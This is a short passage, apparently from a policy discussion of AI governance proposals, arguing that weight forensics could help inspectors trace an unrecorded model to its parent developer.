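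Weight forensics would still be useful under either proposal. If a model appears online with no record and no known developer, the inspector has no training run to audit and no chips to inspect. Comparing its weights with those of known models might identify its parent, and so suggest whose records to request.
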